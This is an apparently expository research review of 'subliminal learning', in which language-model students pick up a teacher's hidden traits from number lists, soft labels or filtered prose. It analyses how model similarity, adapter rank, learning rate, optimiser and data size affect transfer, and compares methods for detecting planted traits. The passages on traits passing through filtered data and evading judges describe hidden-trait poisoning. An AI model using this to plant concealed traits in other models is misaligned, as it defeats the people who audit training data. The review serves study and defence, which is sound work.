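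With this method, students whose teacher was built on another version of Pythia-160M did about as well as students that shared the teacher's base model. Students also acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of more clearly different models, including Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia and a version of OLMo, and two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30, students acquired more of the preference from the other model's teacher than from one built on their own base model. All four failures paired a large Pythia teacher with the smallest Pythia student.

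Soft labels can reveal the preference directly, so this result is not strong evidence that a shared start hardly matters. The text never mentions bears, but the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position. The Pythia-160M teacher put bear-related tokens among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as its base model did. A student from any model family can learn from these probabilities if it uses the same tokens as the teacher. Hinton and colleagues' student similarly learned about the digit 3 from its teacher's probabilities for "3", although its training data contained no 3s.

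To test this, Tang and colleagues computed the loss from only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, then removed 43 tokens for the names of ten animals from it. Transfer fell sharply but didn't disappear when teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, and almost none remained when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was Pythia-410M. Related words may account for some of the transfer that remained between the Pythia-160M models, because the researchers removed only the animal names.

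The test covers only a few pairings, but it suggests that much of the transfer between models through soft labels comes from the probability given to the animal's name. A raised probability for "bear" is arguably a sign of the trait, which would make this closer to ordinary distillation than to subliminal learning. The number lists are better evidence that a shared starting point isn't necessary, even though their effects are smaller.

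### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues found that transfer between two models is often stronger in one direction than in the other. If similarity alone determined transfer, it should be about equally strong in both directions, because any measure of how similar two models are gives the same value whichever one is the teacher. One of their retrained Pythia models passed its preference for dogs strongly to two others through number lists but acquired little from either. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but picked up little from any of them.

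Their formula for snapshots of a single model, which multiplies a teacher factor by a student factor, suggests how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a teacher factor of 0.8 and a student factor of 0.1, while model B has factors of 0.2 and 0.9. Leaving out the formula's correction for closeness, the predicted transfer is:

| | Student from A | Student from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
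| Teacher from A | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Teacher from B | 0.02 | 0.18 |

An experiment that used model A as both teacher and student would find almost no transfer, although A is an excellent teacher. Tang and colleagues fitted the formula within individual models, so it is only a candidate explanation for differences between models. Which models teach or learn best also depends partly on the trait.

Across snapshots of Pythia-160M, transfer through number lists was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a different time in each version of the model. The teachers' preferences don't readily explain the rise, because teachers made from early snapshots already named their animal almost every time. Strong transfer needed both a teacher and a student from late snapshots. The snapshot from step 85,000 taught later snapshots more successfully than it learned from any teacher.

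With soft labels, the abilities to pass on and to acquire the preference both appeared much earlier, and at different times. A teacher from step 2,000 passed the preference to students from much later snapshots, but a student from step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from later teachers, even though those teachers had stronger preferences. The teachers and the training data also differed between the two methods, so soft labels may not be the only reason for the earlier start.

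Teacher and student start from identical weights at every pretraining snapshot, yet number lists pass on little of the preference until late in pretraining. Identical weights are therefore not enough for strong transfer. Weak transfer doesn't strictly require them, since it also occurs in the experiments with different models. Sharing a start makes transfer through number lists much stronger and more reliable, and most of that advantage comes from sharing the trained weights, not just the random initial ones. This fits an explanation in which pretraining creates the links between numbers and animals, and separately trained models end up with only a few of the same links.

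## Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

Even when teacher and student are copies of one model, the same number lists can pass on a trait in one training run and fail to in another. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of training with low-rank adapters. In November, Feng and colleagues replied that much of the effect's apparent fragility came from unsuitable learning rates and too little data.

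### The case for an artefact

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a small Gemma model. They normally trained each student for three passes over 10,000 number lists. They used AdamW, a common optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, at a learning rate of 0.0002.

Transfer first grew and then shrank as the adapter's rank increased. Qwen students of a cat-loving teacher named the cat 11% of the time at rank 2, 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256. The preference for owls peaked at rank 64 and for eagles at rank 128. The preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and no animal preference transferred under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

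The student didn't acquire the preference when training could change all its weights, even though this gave it more freedom to imitate its teacher. Nief and colleagues think that adapters of certain ranks push the student into an odd solution that links the digits to the animal, and that a student with more freedom can fit the digits without that link.

Their second argument concerns the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, and it is normally present in both the students' training and testing. The researchers replaced it with either a version that names ChatGPT or an empty prompt. The table gives the highest rate they found at any rank from 2 to 256.

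| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Wolf | Cat | Owl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% | 39.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | Empty | 13.1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The preferences largely disappear when the prompts differ. (The 19.9% for wolves probably isn't transfer. Students trained with an empty prompt gave nearly the same rates under the ChatGPT prompt, so that prompt seems to favour wolves anyway.)

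But matching prompts don't guarantee transfer either. With the ChatGPT prompt at both stages, the preference for wolves passes almost completely, but the preferences for cats and owls don't pass at all. The match doesn't have to be exact, because some students showed a stronger preference when the default prompt's text moved to the start of the user's message. For owls, the highest rate rose from 21% to 58%. So the context matters, but its effect is hard to predict from the prompts alone.

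### A switch at the word "Qwen"

Nief and colleagues traced most of the trait to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, then narrowed it down to the feed-forward layers in the first half of the network. These layers process each token's activations separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. Earlier research had found that early feed-forward layers add facts about a name when the model processes it. The same mechanism may add the student's new preference to the model's other information about "Qwen".

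The researchers also copied the student's early activations into the base model while it ran with the ChatGPT prompt. The trait appeared even when they copied the activations to other words, but not when they copied them only to the last token before the answer. This suggests that later attention layers have to process the signal before the trait can appear.

When the system prompt is empty, the markers between chat turns play the same role, because they still appear in both training and testing. Without the markers, transfer disappeared.

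The formula for an adapter shows how a word can act as a switch. If x is the list of activations entering a layer, a rank-1 adapter adds

b (a · x)

where a and b are fixed lists of numbers. The direction b is always the same, but its strength, a · x, depends on the text. If a · x is large at "Qwen" and close to zero at "ChatGPT", the student has learned a steering vector that only one of the two prompts turns on. Adapters of higher rank can add several such terms, but Nief and colleagues found that the largest one was enough to recover most of the trait at ranks below 64.

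### A different learning rate for each rank

Feng and colleagues reproduced the upside-down U at a learning rate of 0.0002, then tried several learning rates at each rank. With the best learning rate for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at low ranks and the U disappeared. In a larger dataset of 25,800 lists, transfer also declined from rank 1 to rank 256 for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins. Full fine-tuning on those lists transferred almost nothing.

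Using a single learning rate puts low-rank adapters at a disadvantage here because both groups set α equal to r, which adds the product BA to the layer's weights without scaling it down. B normally starts at zero, and AdamW's first step moves each of its entries by about the learning rate. For a single input, the change in each of the layer's outputs is then a sum of r terms that all have the same sign. At the same learning rate, the first step of a rank-256 adapter therefore moves the output roughly 256 times as far as that of a rank-1 adapter.

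The two sides of the U thus have different causes. Students trained at low ranks did badly because training had barely changed them, while those trained at high ranks did badly at every learning rate that Feng and colleagues tried on 10,000 lists. Step size may also explain why different animals peaked at different ranks, since a higher rank means larger steps at a fixed learning rate, and some preferences need larger steps to pass on. Nief and colleagues suggested instead that some preferences need more directions. But preferences for kangaroos, frogs and rabbits passed strongly even at rank 1, though only within a narrow range of learning rates that were higher than those for cats.

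Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, after excluding students that no longer wrote normal prose. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on number lists held out of training. When the researchers chose the rate that way, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but it was low at every rank for owls and dogs. Their results therefore show what preferences a student can acquire, but with ordinary tuning it would sometimes not acquire them.

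### Penalties and more data

Using a low rank is a form of regularisation, which restricts how freely a model can fit its training data. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter has only 8,000 adjustable numbers, while a rank-256 adapter has about two million. Feng and colleagues found that regularisation made the student's answers about animals more likely to change, even though it keeps the student closer to the original model.

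One experiment tested this with penalties that shrink the adapter's entries a little after each training step. An L2 penalty shrinks every entry by the same proportion, while an L1 penalty shrinks each by a fixed amount and sets small entries to zero. On 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student named the cat 0% of the time without a penalty, 78% with an L2 penalty and 80% with an L1 penalty. The rank and the data were the same in all three cases, so low rank isn't the only thing that produces transfer. In a related experiment, where the teacher wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers, penalties increased transfer much less under full fine-tuning.

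More data had a similar effect:

- With 10,000 lists, adapters of rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats.
- With 500,000 lists, every rank acquired it strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students.
- For dogs, full fine-tuning needed a million lists.

Repeating the same lists is less effective than training on more distinct ones. Feng and colleagues trained some students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 passes, or 400,000 examples counting repeats. The preference kept rising slowly, but high-rank students still ended up with a much weaker preference than those trained for two passes on 25,800 lists, or 51,600 examples. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce the repeated lists and had stopped improving on new ones.

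*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* gives independent support from experiments with 100,000 lists and Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Training made the student about 48 times as likely to answer with the teacher's favourite at rank 8, and still about 31 times as likely at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of the cat teacher also generated cats more often than the original model did.

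### Is the trait part of the simplest solution?

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions, and that the simple solution here includes the trait. A student can fit the lists by memorising them, but then each new list adds something to memorise. It can also fit them by learning the general shift that the cat prompt causes, which takes the same change whether there are 10,000 lists or a million. Low ranks, penalties and more unique data all make memorising harder, so the student is more likely to learn the general shift, and the preference for cats with it.

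The weight changes fit this idea. In the rank-128 student trained without a penalty, the change was spread over an estimated 37 directions per weight matrix, and the student had no preference for cats. With the L2 penalty, the estimate was 1.4 directions, and the largest direction alone produced the preference 72% of the time.

In a fully fine-tuned student that had learned a preference for owls from a million lists, the change was spread over about 1,900 directions. The eight largest alone gave a rate of 19%, but when the researchers scaled them up to the size of the whole change, the rate was 86%, the same as for the full student. So even in this student a few directions could produce the preference, though they are never that strong without the scaling.

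If the hypothesis is right, a more complex trait should pass best at a higher rank. Feng and colleagues tested this with a teacher that answers in French whenever a question contains a female name. Its students learned from soft labels on number lists, and the trait passed best at ranks 3 to 8. It didn't pass under full fine-tuning, even though those students matched the teacher's probabilities as well as the others did. The study used only one such teacher, and its adapter had rank 8, so the best rank for the student may reflect the teacher's rank rather than the trait's complexity.

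The handwritten-digit experiment allows more control, because the researchers could limit the teacher's weight change to a chosen rank. As they raised the student's rank, its accuracy stopped rising near the teacher's rank. With a rank-1 teacher, transfer was flat at low student ranks and fell at high ones, much as it does for favourite animals.

The weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody has a measure of how simple a trait is for a particular model. Without one, researchers could easily call a trait simple just because it passed at rank 1. A measure they could compute before training would make the hypothesis much easier to test.

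### Does the student need an adaptive optimiser?

Blank and colleagues concluded that language models need an adaptive optimiser, such as AdamW, for subliminal learning. An adaptive optimiser divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so all weights move at a similar pace, whereas plain gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights without this adjustment.

Their explanation is that a small but consistent part of the gradient points along the teacher's steering vector, but under SGD its effect is swamped by much larger updates to a few weights in the adapter, whose gradients are far bigger than the rest. Suppose one weight's gradient jumps between +100 and −100 from batch to batch, while another's is always 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD moves the first weight back and forth by 0.01 at every step, and the second by a total of 0.01 in 1,000 steps.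 An adaptive optimiser moves both by about 0.0001 per step, so in 1,000 steps the second weight moves about 0.1, ten times as far as under SGD, and the first weight's jumps are 100 times smaller.

Blank and colleagues tested this by setting the 10% of weights with the largest gradients to zero and freezing them. They trained the other weights with the same step size for all, as in SGD, and the student picked up the preference for cats. It didn't under ordinary SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rate to reach about the same final training loss as with Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

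Other researchers did get transfer with SGD. Nief and colleagues found it about as effective as AdamW on 10,000 lists in Qwen, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate this with the same settings. Feng and colleagues' SGD students acquired the preference from 100,000 different lists at a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times the rate they used for AdamW. When they instead repeated 10,000 lists for the same number of steps, only AdamW transferred the preference. This fits Blank and colleagues' result but doesn't explain why Nief and colleagues got transfer with 10,000 lists.

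Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, in Pythia-160M. They tested two optimisers with each of two training methods, using a range of learning rates for each combination. The teachers preferred dogs or lions, and every student made 20 passes through 10,000 lists. With rank-8 adapters, SGD worked at least as well as AdamW, at a learning rate several hundred times higher.

Under full fine-tuning, SGD passed on the preferences, but AdamW didn't at any of eight learning rates. This is the reverse of what Blank and colleagues would predict, since AdamW is the adaptive optimiser. AdamW did change the students, because at one of those rates their predictions of ordinary text deteriorated at least as much as under SGD. It may have failed to pass on the preferences because it enlarges many tiny gradients and so spreads the change over more directions, but the experiment doesn't test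 this. The successful SGD students also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer wouldn't choose this setting.

| Study | Model | Number lists | Weights trained | Optimiser | Learning rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | Rank 8 | AdamW | 0.0002 | Cat 39% |
| | | 10,000 | Rank 256 | AdamW | 0.0002 | Cat 1% |
| | | 10,000 | All | – | – | No transfer |
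| | | 10,000 | Adapter | SGD | – | Similar to AdamW |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | Rank 8 | AdamW | 0.0001 | Cat 68% |
| | | 10,000 | Rank 8 | SGD | Set to match Adam's loss | No transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | Rank 128 | AdamW | Tuned | Cat 0% |
| | | 10,000 | Rank 128, L2 penalty | AdamW | Tuned | Cat 78% |
| | | 25,800 | Rank 1 | AdamW | Tuned | Cat 87% |
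| | | 25,800 | All | AdamW | Tuned | Cat 3% |
| | | 1,000,000 | All | AdamW | Tuned | Owl 86% |
| | | 10,000, repeated | Rank 8 | SGD | 1 and 3 | No transfer |
| | | 100,000 | Rank 8 | SGD | 3 | Transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | Rank 8 | AdamW or SGD | Tuned | Transfer |
| | | 10,000 | All | AdamW | Eight rates | No transfer |
| | | 10,000 | All | SGD | Tuned | Transfer, weaker than with adapters |

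Experiments with better tuning and more data have refuted the claim that the effect exists only with low-rank adapters, and the upside-down U was largely due to the fixed learning rate. Full fine-tuning with AdamW on about 10,000 lists still passes on little or nothing, unless the teacher got its preference from a steering vector. The findings about system prompts also stand for now, because Feng and colleagues tested their students only with the default prompt. It would be useful to know whether a student fully fine-tuned on a million lists also loses its preference when the prompt changes.

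### What the four accounts predict

The theorem about starting weights applies to both adapters and full fine-tuning, but it covers only plain gradient steps. In the two-weight model, where the teacher had moved by (1, 2), a plain step on the input (1, −0.25) took the student closer to the teacher. AdamW's first step would move the two weights by about the same amount η in opposite directions, to (η, −η). The inner product of this step with the teacher's move is −η, so the student would move away from the teacher. The theorem therefore fits Tang and colleagues' result under full fine-tuning, but it can't explain why AdamW works so well with adapters.

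The divergence-token and weak-correlation accounts both predict that unique data matters, because repeating lists adds no new divergence tokens and doesn't average out their chance patterns. If the lists are independent, the signal-to-noise ratio is about seven times higher with 500,000 lists than with 10,000, while repeating the 10,000 leaves it unchanged. Soft labels don't have this sampling noise, and when Tang and colleagues used them, a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Neither account explains why the student's rank matters.

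The steering-vector account explains the effect of rank best. A rank-1 adapter can add little more than one direction at each layer, and it transfers simple preferences better than an adapter of any other rank. If one vector is the whole signal, even a high-rank student should learn it easily. Feng and colleagues confirmed this with steered teachers, whose preferences passed equally well at every rank from 1 to 256, and also passed under full fine-tuning, with only 10,000 lists. Blank and colleagues also found that students of steered teachers learned the vector under full fine-tuning, though less closely. A prompt's effect is probably harder to separate from the quirks of individual lists, which would explain why students of prompted teachers need more regularisation. The account must also allow for a vector that the prompt can switch on and off, instead of one that is always present.

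The same experiments weaken one of the steering explanation's best predictions, that frogs and rabbits don't pass because steering never makes Qwen name them. Feng and colleagues found that both passed strongly at rank 1 with a higher learning rate. They trained one student per animal and counted mentions in everyday answers instead of asking for a favourite, so the comparison with Blank and colleagues' students isn't exact. But the result suggests that some traits seemed unable to pass only because the students were trained with the wrong settings.

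## Is the signal meaningless, and can it be read?

None of the four accounts explains why an owl prompt makes some numbers more likely than others. The cause may be associations that the model learned from text. Cats have nine lives, for example, so a cat-loving teacher might write more nines. Or the link may be an accident of the weights, arising from random initialisation, rounding errors or the way a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Hadley and Gultepe call changes of the first kind semantic and those of the second non-semantic.

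Whether the signal has meaning matters to anyone who filters training data. If it consists of learned associations, such as a link between certain numbers and cats, a reader who knows the same associations could in principle find and remove them, but if it depends on accidents of one model's weights, an outsider couldn't recognise it in the numbers. In its summary of the original study, Anthropic describes the signals as non-semantic and warns that filtering may not remove them. The evidence that they were non-semantic was mostly that filters and judges had found nothing in the lists of numbers.

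### Adding noise to the weights

Hadley and Gultepe looked for positive evidence. They reasoned that if accidental links carry the preference, a model with more accidents in its weights should pass it on more strongly. If learned associations carry it, random changes to the weights should drown them out. They replaced each weight matrix W with

W + σ · std(W) · ε

where std(W) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries and ε is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They set σ to 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama, the strongest noise at which each model could still follow the instructions for writing lists. In Llama they had to leave the attention weights alone. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student.

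With noise, the gain in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. The noise alone hardly changed which animals the models named.

This suggests that accidental links can carry a preference, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in an ordinary model. Suppose that without noise, training raises the rate for an animal by 20 percentage points, entirely through learned associations. If noise cut that effect to 10 points but added 28 points through new accidental links, the total would be 38 points, or 1.9 times the original. The experiment would give the same result even though accidental links played no part in the original effect.

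The noise could also strengthen transfer without creating new links. A damaged model is probably less sure which digit comes next, and a prompt leaves more evidence in the output when the model is unsure. If the probability of the more likely of two digits falls from 90% to 60%, the same small shift in logits provides about 2.7 times as much evidence for the trait. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by scoring the noisy teacher's lists with and without the animal prompt.

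A better test would give the teacher and student different noise. If new accidental links carry the extra preference, it should disappear, because the two models would no longer share those links. Hadley and Gultepe say they didn't run this test and can't be certain that noise drives the effect in the original models.

Long and Paulo's finding that the effective numbers vary with the random seed and data order is more convincing evidence against learned associations. An association between cats and the number nine, for example, should survive such a change because the training text still says that cats have nine lives. However, Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between separately trained models, so a small part of the signal may be shared, and that part could consist of learned associations.

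### Related traits pass together

Hadley and Gultepe go further and suggest treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. Deep random networks don't map similar inputs to similar outputs, so we would have no particular reason to expect a prompt about lions and one about tigers to produce similar lists.

The October 2026 experiments by Zhao and Zhong are evidence against this view. The researchers sorted 30 colours into six groups by hue, and did the same for 30 cities by region and 30 animals by kind. They measured how much each answer's probability rose after training, then subtracted the average rise for that teacher and the average rise for that answer. Without this correction, a colour that becomes more likely after any training would look related to every other colour.

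They did this in 30 conditions, which covered five models and several kinds of data, including numbers, random tokens, chemical symbols, code and solutions to maths problems. In every condition, answers from the teacher's own group rose more than answers from other groups. The average difference ranged from a factor of 1.03, which is barely noticeable, to about 340.

Students often shift more toward a related answer than toward the teacher's own. In 75% of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's, and in 56%, an answer from the same group did. For example, one teacher preferred vermilion. After 50 training steps, its student had become more likely to answer "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" by similar factors. By the end, "red" was about 50,000 times as likely as in a control student and "scarlet" about 500 times, but "vermilion" was only 1.2 times as likely,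 so a test that looked only for "vermilion" would have found almost nothing. The factors for "red" and "scarlet" are so large because the original model nearly always answers "blue".

These clusters could arise inside the student, so they don't show that the numbers themselves carry meaning. If the student learns a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues argue, the vector for vermilion will resemble the one for red, and adding the vermilion vector will make both answers more likely. This would happen even if the digits the student learned from were arbitrary.

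In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, traits whose prompts shifted the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways tended to transfer to each other. Related prompts therefore seem to leave related patterns in the numbers, which suggests that the data also contain the clusters. This is evidence against the teacher scrambling everything, but the patterns could still be accidental.

For example, suppose each colour prompt adds a two-number vector to a model's activations, and the logit of the digit 7 changes by the inner product of that vector with a second, arbitrary vector. The second vector is (0.4, −0.7) in one model and (−0.5, 0.3) in another.

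| Prompt | Vector | Change in the logit of 7, first model | Change in the logit of 7, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 0.2) | +0.26 | −0.44 |
| Scarlet | (1, 0.3) | +0.19 | −0.41 |
| Blue | (−1, 0.2) | −0.54 | +0.56 |

In both models, a love of red and a love of scarlet shift the probability of 7 in the same direction, and a love of blue shifts it in the opposite direction. But a love of red makes 7 more likely in the first model and less likely in the second. Both models get the similarity between red and scarlet from human language, which doesn't determine whether a love of red makes 7 more or less likely.

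Most likely, the traits have meaning inside the model, but the digit patterns they produce are mostly arbitrary. This fits Long and Paulo's result and Zhao and Zhong's finding that the pattern of transfer between groups is fairly similar across model families (median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals). But their evidence is mainly correlational, and their teachers and students always shared a base model. A more direct test would compare how the same 30 prompts shift the number probabilities in separately trained models.

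### Filtered prose is a different case

In related experiments, the teacher writes prose instead of numbers. A teacher with a preference for a target such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests, and a filter then removes every answer that refers to the target. Some papers call this phantom transfer. Unlike number lists, such prose readily carries a preference across model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model wrote the text, and students from the Qwen and OLMo families acquired the preference as well as a smaller Gemma model did.

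The same post describes this as not strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended requests keep associations with the target. Later inspection supports that description. Feng and colleagues went through a published Catholicism dataset and listed words that suggest the religion without naming it, such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". About one answer in 200 contained such a word. They then gave a sample of the answers to a different judge model with the original filtering instructions. It rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained a listed word, but only 2% of the others.

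Feng and colleagues also regenerated the dataset and filtered it with the new judge. Rank-1 students trained on this version named Catholicism about half as often as those trained on the earlier version, and the gap was wider at rank 256, though the researchers ran only one seed. Much of the transfer therefore seems to depend on traces that a better judge can find. The rest could come from fainter traces that the new judge also missed, or from accidental links like those in number lists.

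Researchers can also recover the trait from this kind of text without knowing it in advance. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) reports an unsupervised method, GradDiff, that identifies the planted trait in phantom-transfer data.

Pooling these results with those from number lists would be a mistake. A paragraph of advice has a tone and a choice of topic, which another model family can learn from in the ordinary way, and a list of three-digit numbers has neither. Transfer from Gemma to Qwen through prose is therefore no evidence that a trait can pass between them through number lists. The finding that a stricter judge weakens transfer through prose also gives no reason to expect that it would remove the signal from number lists.

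### Recovering the prompt from the numbers

The first attempts to detect the trait in number lists failed, both when language models judged the lists and when they were given many examples as input. What can be learned from the lists depends on the reader, and all the methods that have since worked use the weights of a model involved in the experiment.

One of these methods is the search by Hu and colleagues (September 2026) for the system prompt that makes the lists most probable. For any candidate prompt s, the expected loss on the teacher's lists is

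a constant + the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to those under s

The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, for the teacher's own prompt, so no other prompt can do better on average. This assumes unlimited, unfiltered data. In practice the search is approximate, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

Their method, SALVE, works in two stages. First, gradient descent finds 128 vectors that make the number lists as probable as possible when used in place of the words of a system prompt. Second, because these vectors don't correspond to words, the researchers put them in the model's system prompt and ask the model to repeat that prompt. The model writes candidate sentences one at a time, and the method keeps those that give the lowest loss on 256 of the lists when used as an actual system prompt.

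They tested SALVE on Qwen's lists for cats, dogs, eagles and owls, with five runs per animal. They also tried seven common ways of optimising a prompt, none of which asks the model to put learned vectors into words:

| System prompt | Loss on new lists | Runs that named the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by the best of the seven other methods | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
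| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – |

SALVE's best prompt for the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The best of the other methods produced gibberish that still closed about 60% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the teacher's own. With that method's prompts, the model named the target animal 9% of the time, compared with 88% for SALVE's. So a prompt can fit the numbers fairly well and have almost nothing to do with the animal. The same puzzle arises when a student's weights change.

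Asking the model to put the vectors into words seems to be the decisive step. An earlier method that also does this named the animal in 17 of 20 runs, and picking the best of many attempts worked as well as the sentence-by-sentence search. Nobody understands well why models can describe such vectors, and the descriptions can include made-up details. For example, a prompt that SALVE recovered from preference data selected for sycophancy includes a warning about being judgmental about carbs. A recovered prompt is a good indication of which trait to test for, but someone still has to test the student.

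SALVE also works on lists that barely affect the student, so a successful reading shows that the data contain the trait, but not that a student will learn it.

Hadley and Gultepe tried to read the trait from gradients. They ran the original model on the number lists and averaged the gradient of the loss with respect to its activations at one layer. For steered teachers in Gemma, the average gradient clearly lined up with the vector that had steered the teacher, and it worked moderately well as a steering vector itself. In Llama, the match was weaker and steering with the gradient had no coherent effect. For prompted teachers, the gradients were not informative in either model.

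Hadley and Gultepe learned nothing from the activations, even about steered teachers, which fits the earlier failure to detect the trait by giving a model the lists to read. With the gradients, they found the match only because they already had the correct vectors to compare with, and they doubt they would have identified the animals otherwise.

### Recovering the trait from trained students

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, don't need candidate traits, but they need several different datasets from the same teacher. They train a separate student on each dataset and compare the weight changes. They expect the trait to change every student in much the same way, while the skills that the tasks require vary between students.

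Let Δ̄ be the average weight change and S the covariance matrix of the changes across students. The estimated trait direction is

S⁻¹Δ̄

scaled to length 1. For example, suppose four students change by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along some perpendicular direction for a useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average points mostly towards the skill. But the variances are 0.01 and 9, and the two sets of changes are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, and the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

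Egan and colleagues tested this in Qwen with ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names or minerals, code, reasoning and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine students, then edited the tenth by subtracting α times the part of its weight change that lies along that direction. With a suitable α between 0 and 1, the animal preference disappeared and task performance stayed intact.

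To find out what the direction represents, they raised α much further. Between about 5 and 8, the model again mentioned the animal, even in answers to unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Its performance on the task had already dropped sharply by then, and at higher values it wrote nonsense. The model named the animal as both its favourite and its least favourite, although any α above 1 pushes it past its starting point in the opposite direction, which might be expected to make it only dislike owls. Perhaps the direction represents the animal more than the liking.

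The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no trait, so it can only suggest where to look. The experiments also suited the method, which requires the trait to change all the students alike. The teacher had the same system prompt in every task, which made this likely. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor, might not change all the students in the same way.

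The simplest method needs no training data at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) introduces a "weight lens", which compares a student's adapter with the base model's representations of words. The score of a word w is

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔWₘ‖²

Here τ_w is the direction in the base model's activations that distinguishes the word from other candidates, and ΔWₘ is the adapter's change to one of the matrices that write into those activations. The score sums over the layers that the method examines, and a high score means that the adapter writes strongly along the word's direction.

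The researchers applied this to 30 students of Qwen3-VL teachers with a preference for cats, owls, eagles, crimson, teal or purple. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the correct one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, the top word was closely related to the correct one. It was "kitten" for all five cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. When the researchers used ten students of a teacher without a trait as a reference, the scores also separated students with a trait from students without one almost perfectly.

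The lens did better than questioning the students. When the researchers ranked 30 possible answers by how much their log-probability had risen since training began, the correct one came first for only five of the 30 students, because related answers such as "hawk" and "scarlet" had gained more. The lens ranked the correct answer first for 25. It also did better than reading the average change in the student's activations, where generic words such as "awesome" came first unless the researchers used other students for comparison. Hadley and Gultepe had also failed to find the animal in the average activation change of students whose teachers were prompted, so these students' weights may be easier to read than their activations.

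In these readings, the weight change that the arbitrary-looking numbers produce matches the ordinary concept of a cat, and the next-closest matches are concepts with related meanings.

The evidence is less clear on whether the student also picks up the teacher's attitude. Students of teachers that hate cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of teachers that love cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But the attitude made a large difference for crimson, where the figures were 3% for students of teachers that hate it and 65% for students of teachers that love it.

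The students' weights contain the attitude even where their answers hardly show it. For the 19 students whose teachers hated an animal or colour, the lens ranked words such as "coward" and "stressful" highest, and the trait itself was never in the top ten. A version that used all layers ranked "disgusting" first for all 19. The researchers then removed the direction of the top word, ranked the remaining words again and repeated this for 20 words, which revealed the hated animal or colour for 10 students. When they used phrases instead of single words, the correct one, such as "hate owl", ranked first for 11.

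An auditor's choice of method depends on what they have and what they already suspect:

| Method | Training data needed | Weights needed | Candidate traits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt search (Hu and colleagues) | One dataset | The original model | None |
| Gradients (Hadley and Gultepe) | One dataset | The original model | A vector for each candidate |
| Comparing students (Egan and colleagues) | Several varied datasets from one teacher | The base model | None |
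| Weight lens (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*) | None | The student and its base model | A word list, which can be very broad |

Researchers have so far tested all four methods on traits they planted themselves, most of them preferences for something with a one-word name. A habit such as giving slightly worse advice to certain users would be harder to find, since no single word on a list describes it. Hu and colleagues' search could in principle produce a full description, but they expect a single prompt to capture only a dataset's most prominent effects.

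## Can new abilities pass, or only existing tendencies?

The base model could already show most of the traits in these experiments. Qwen can describe a cat and will write that it loves cats if a prompt tells it to, so training only has to make the student write this more often. But a teacher can also learn to do something that its base model can't. If a student picks up that ability from unrelated text, the text must carry more information about the teacher than is needed to make a familiar behaviour more frequent.

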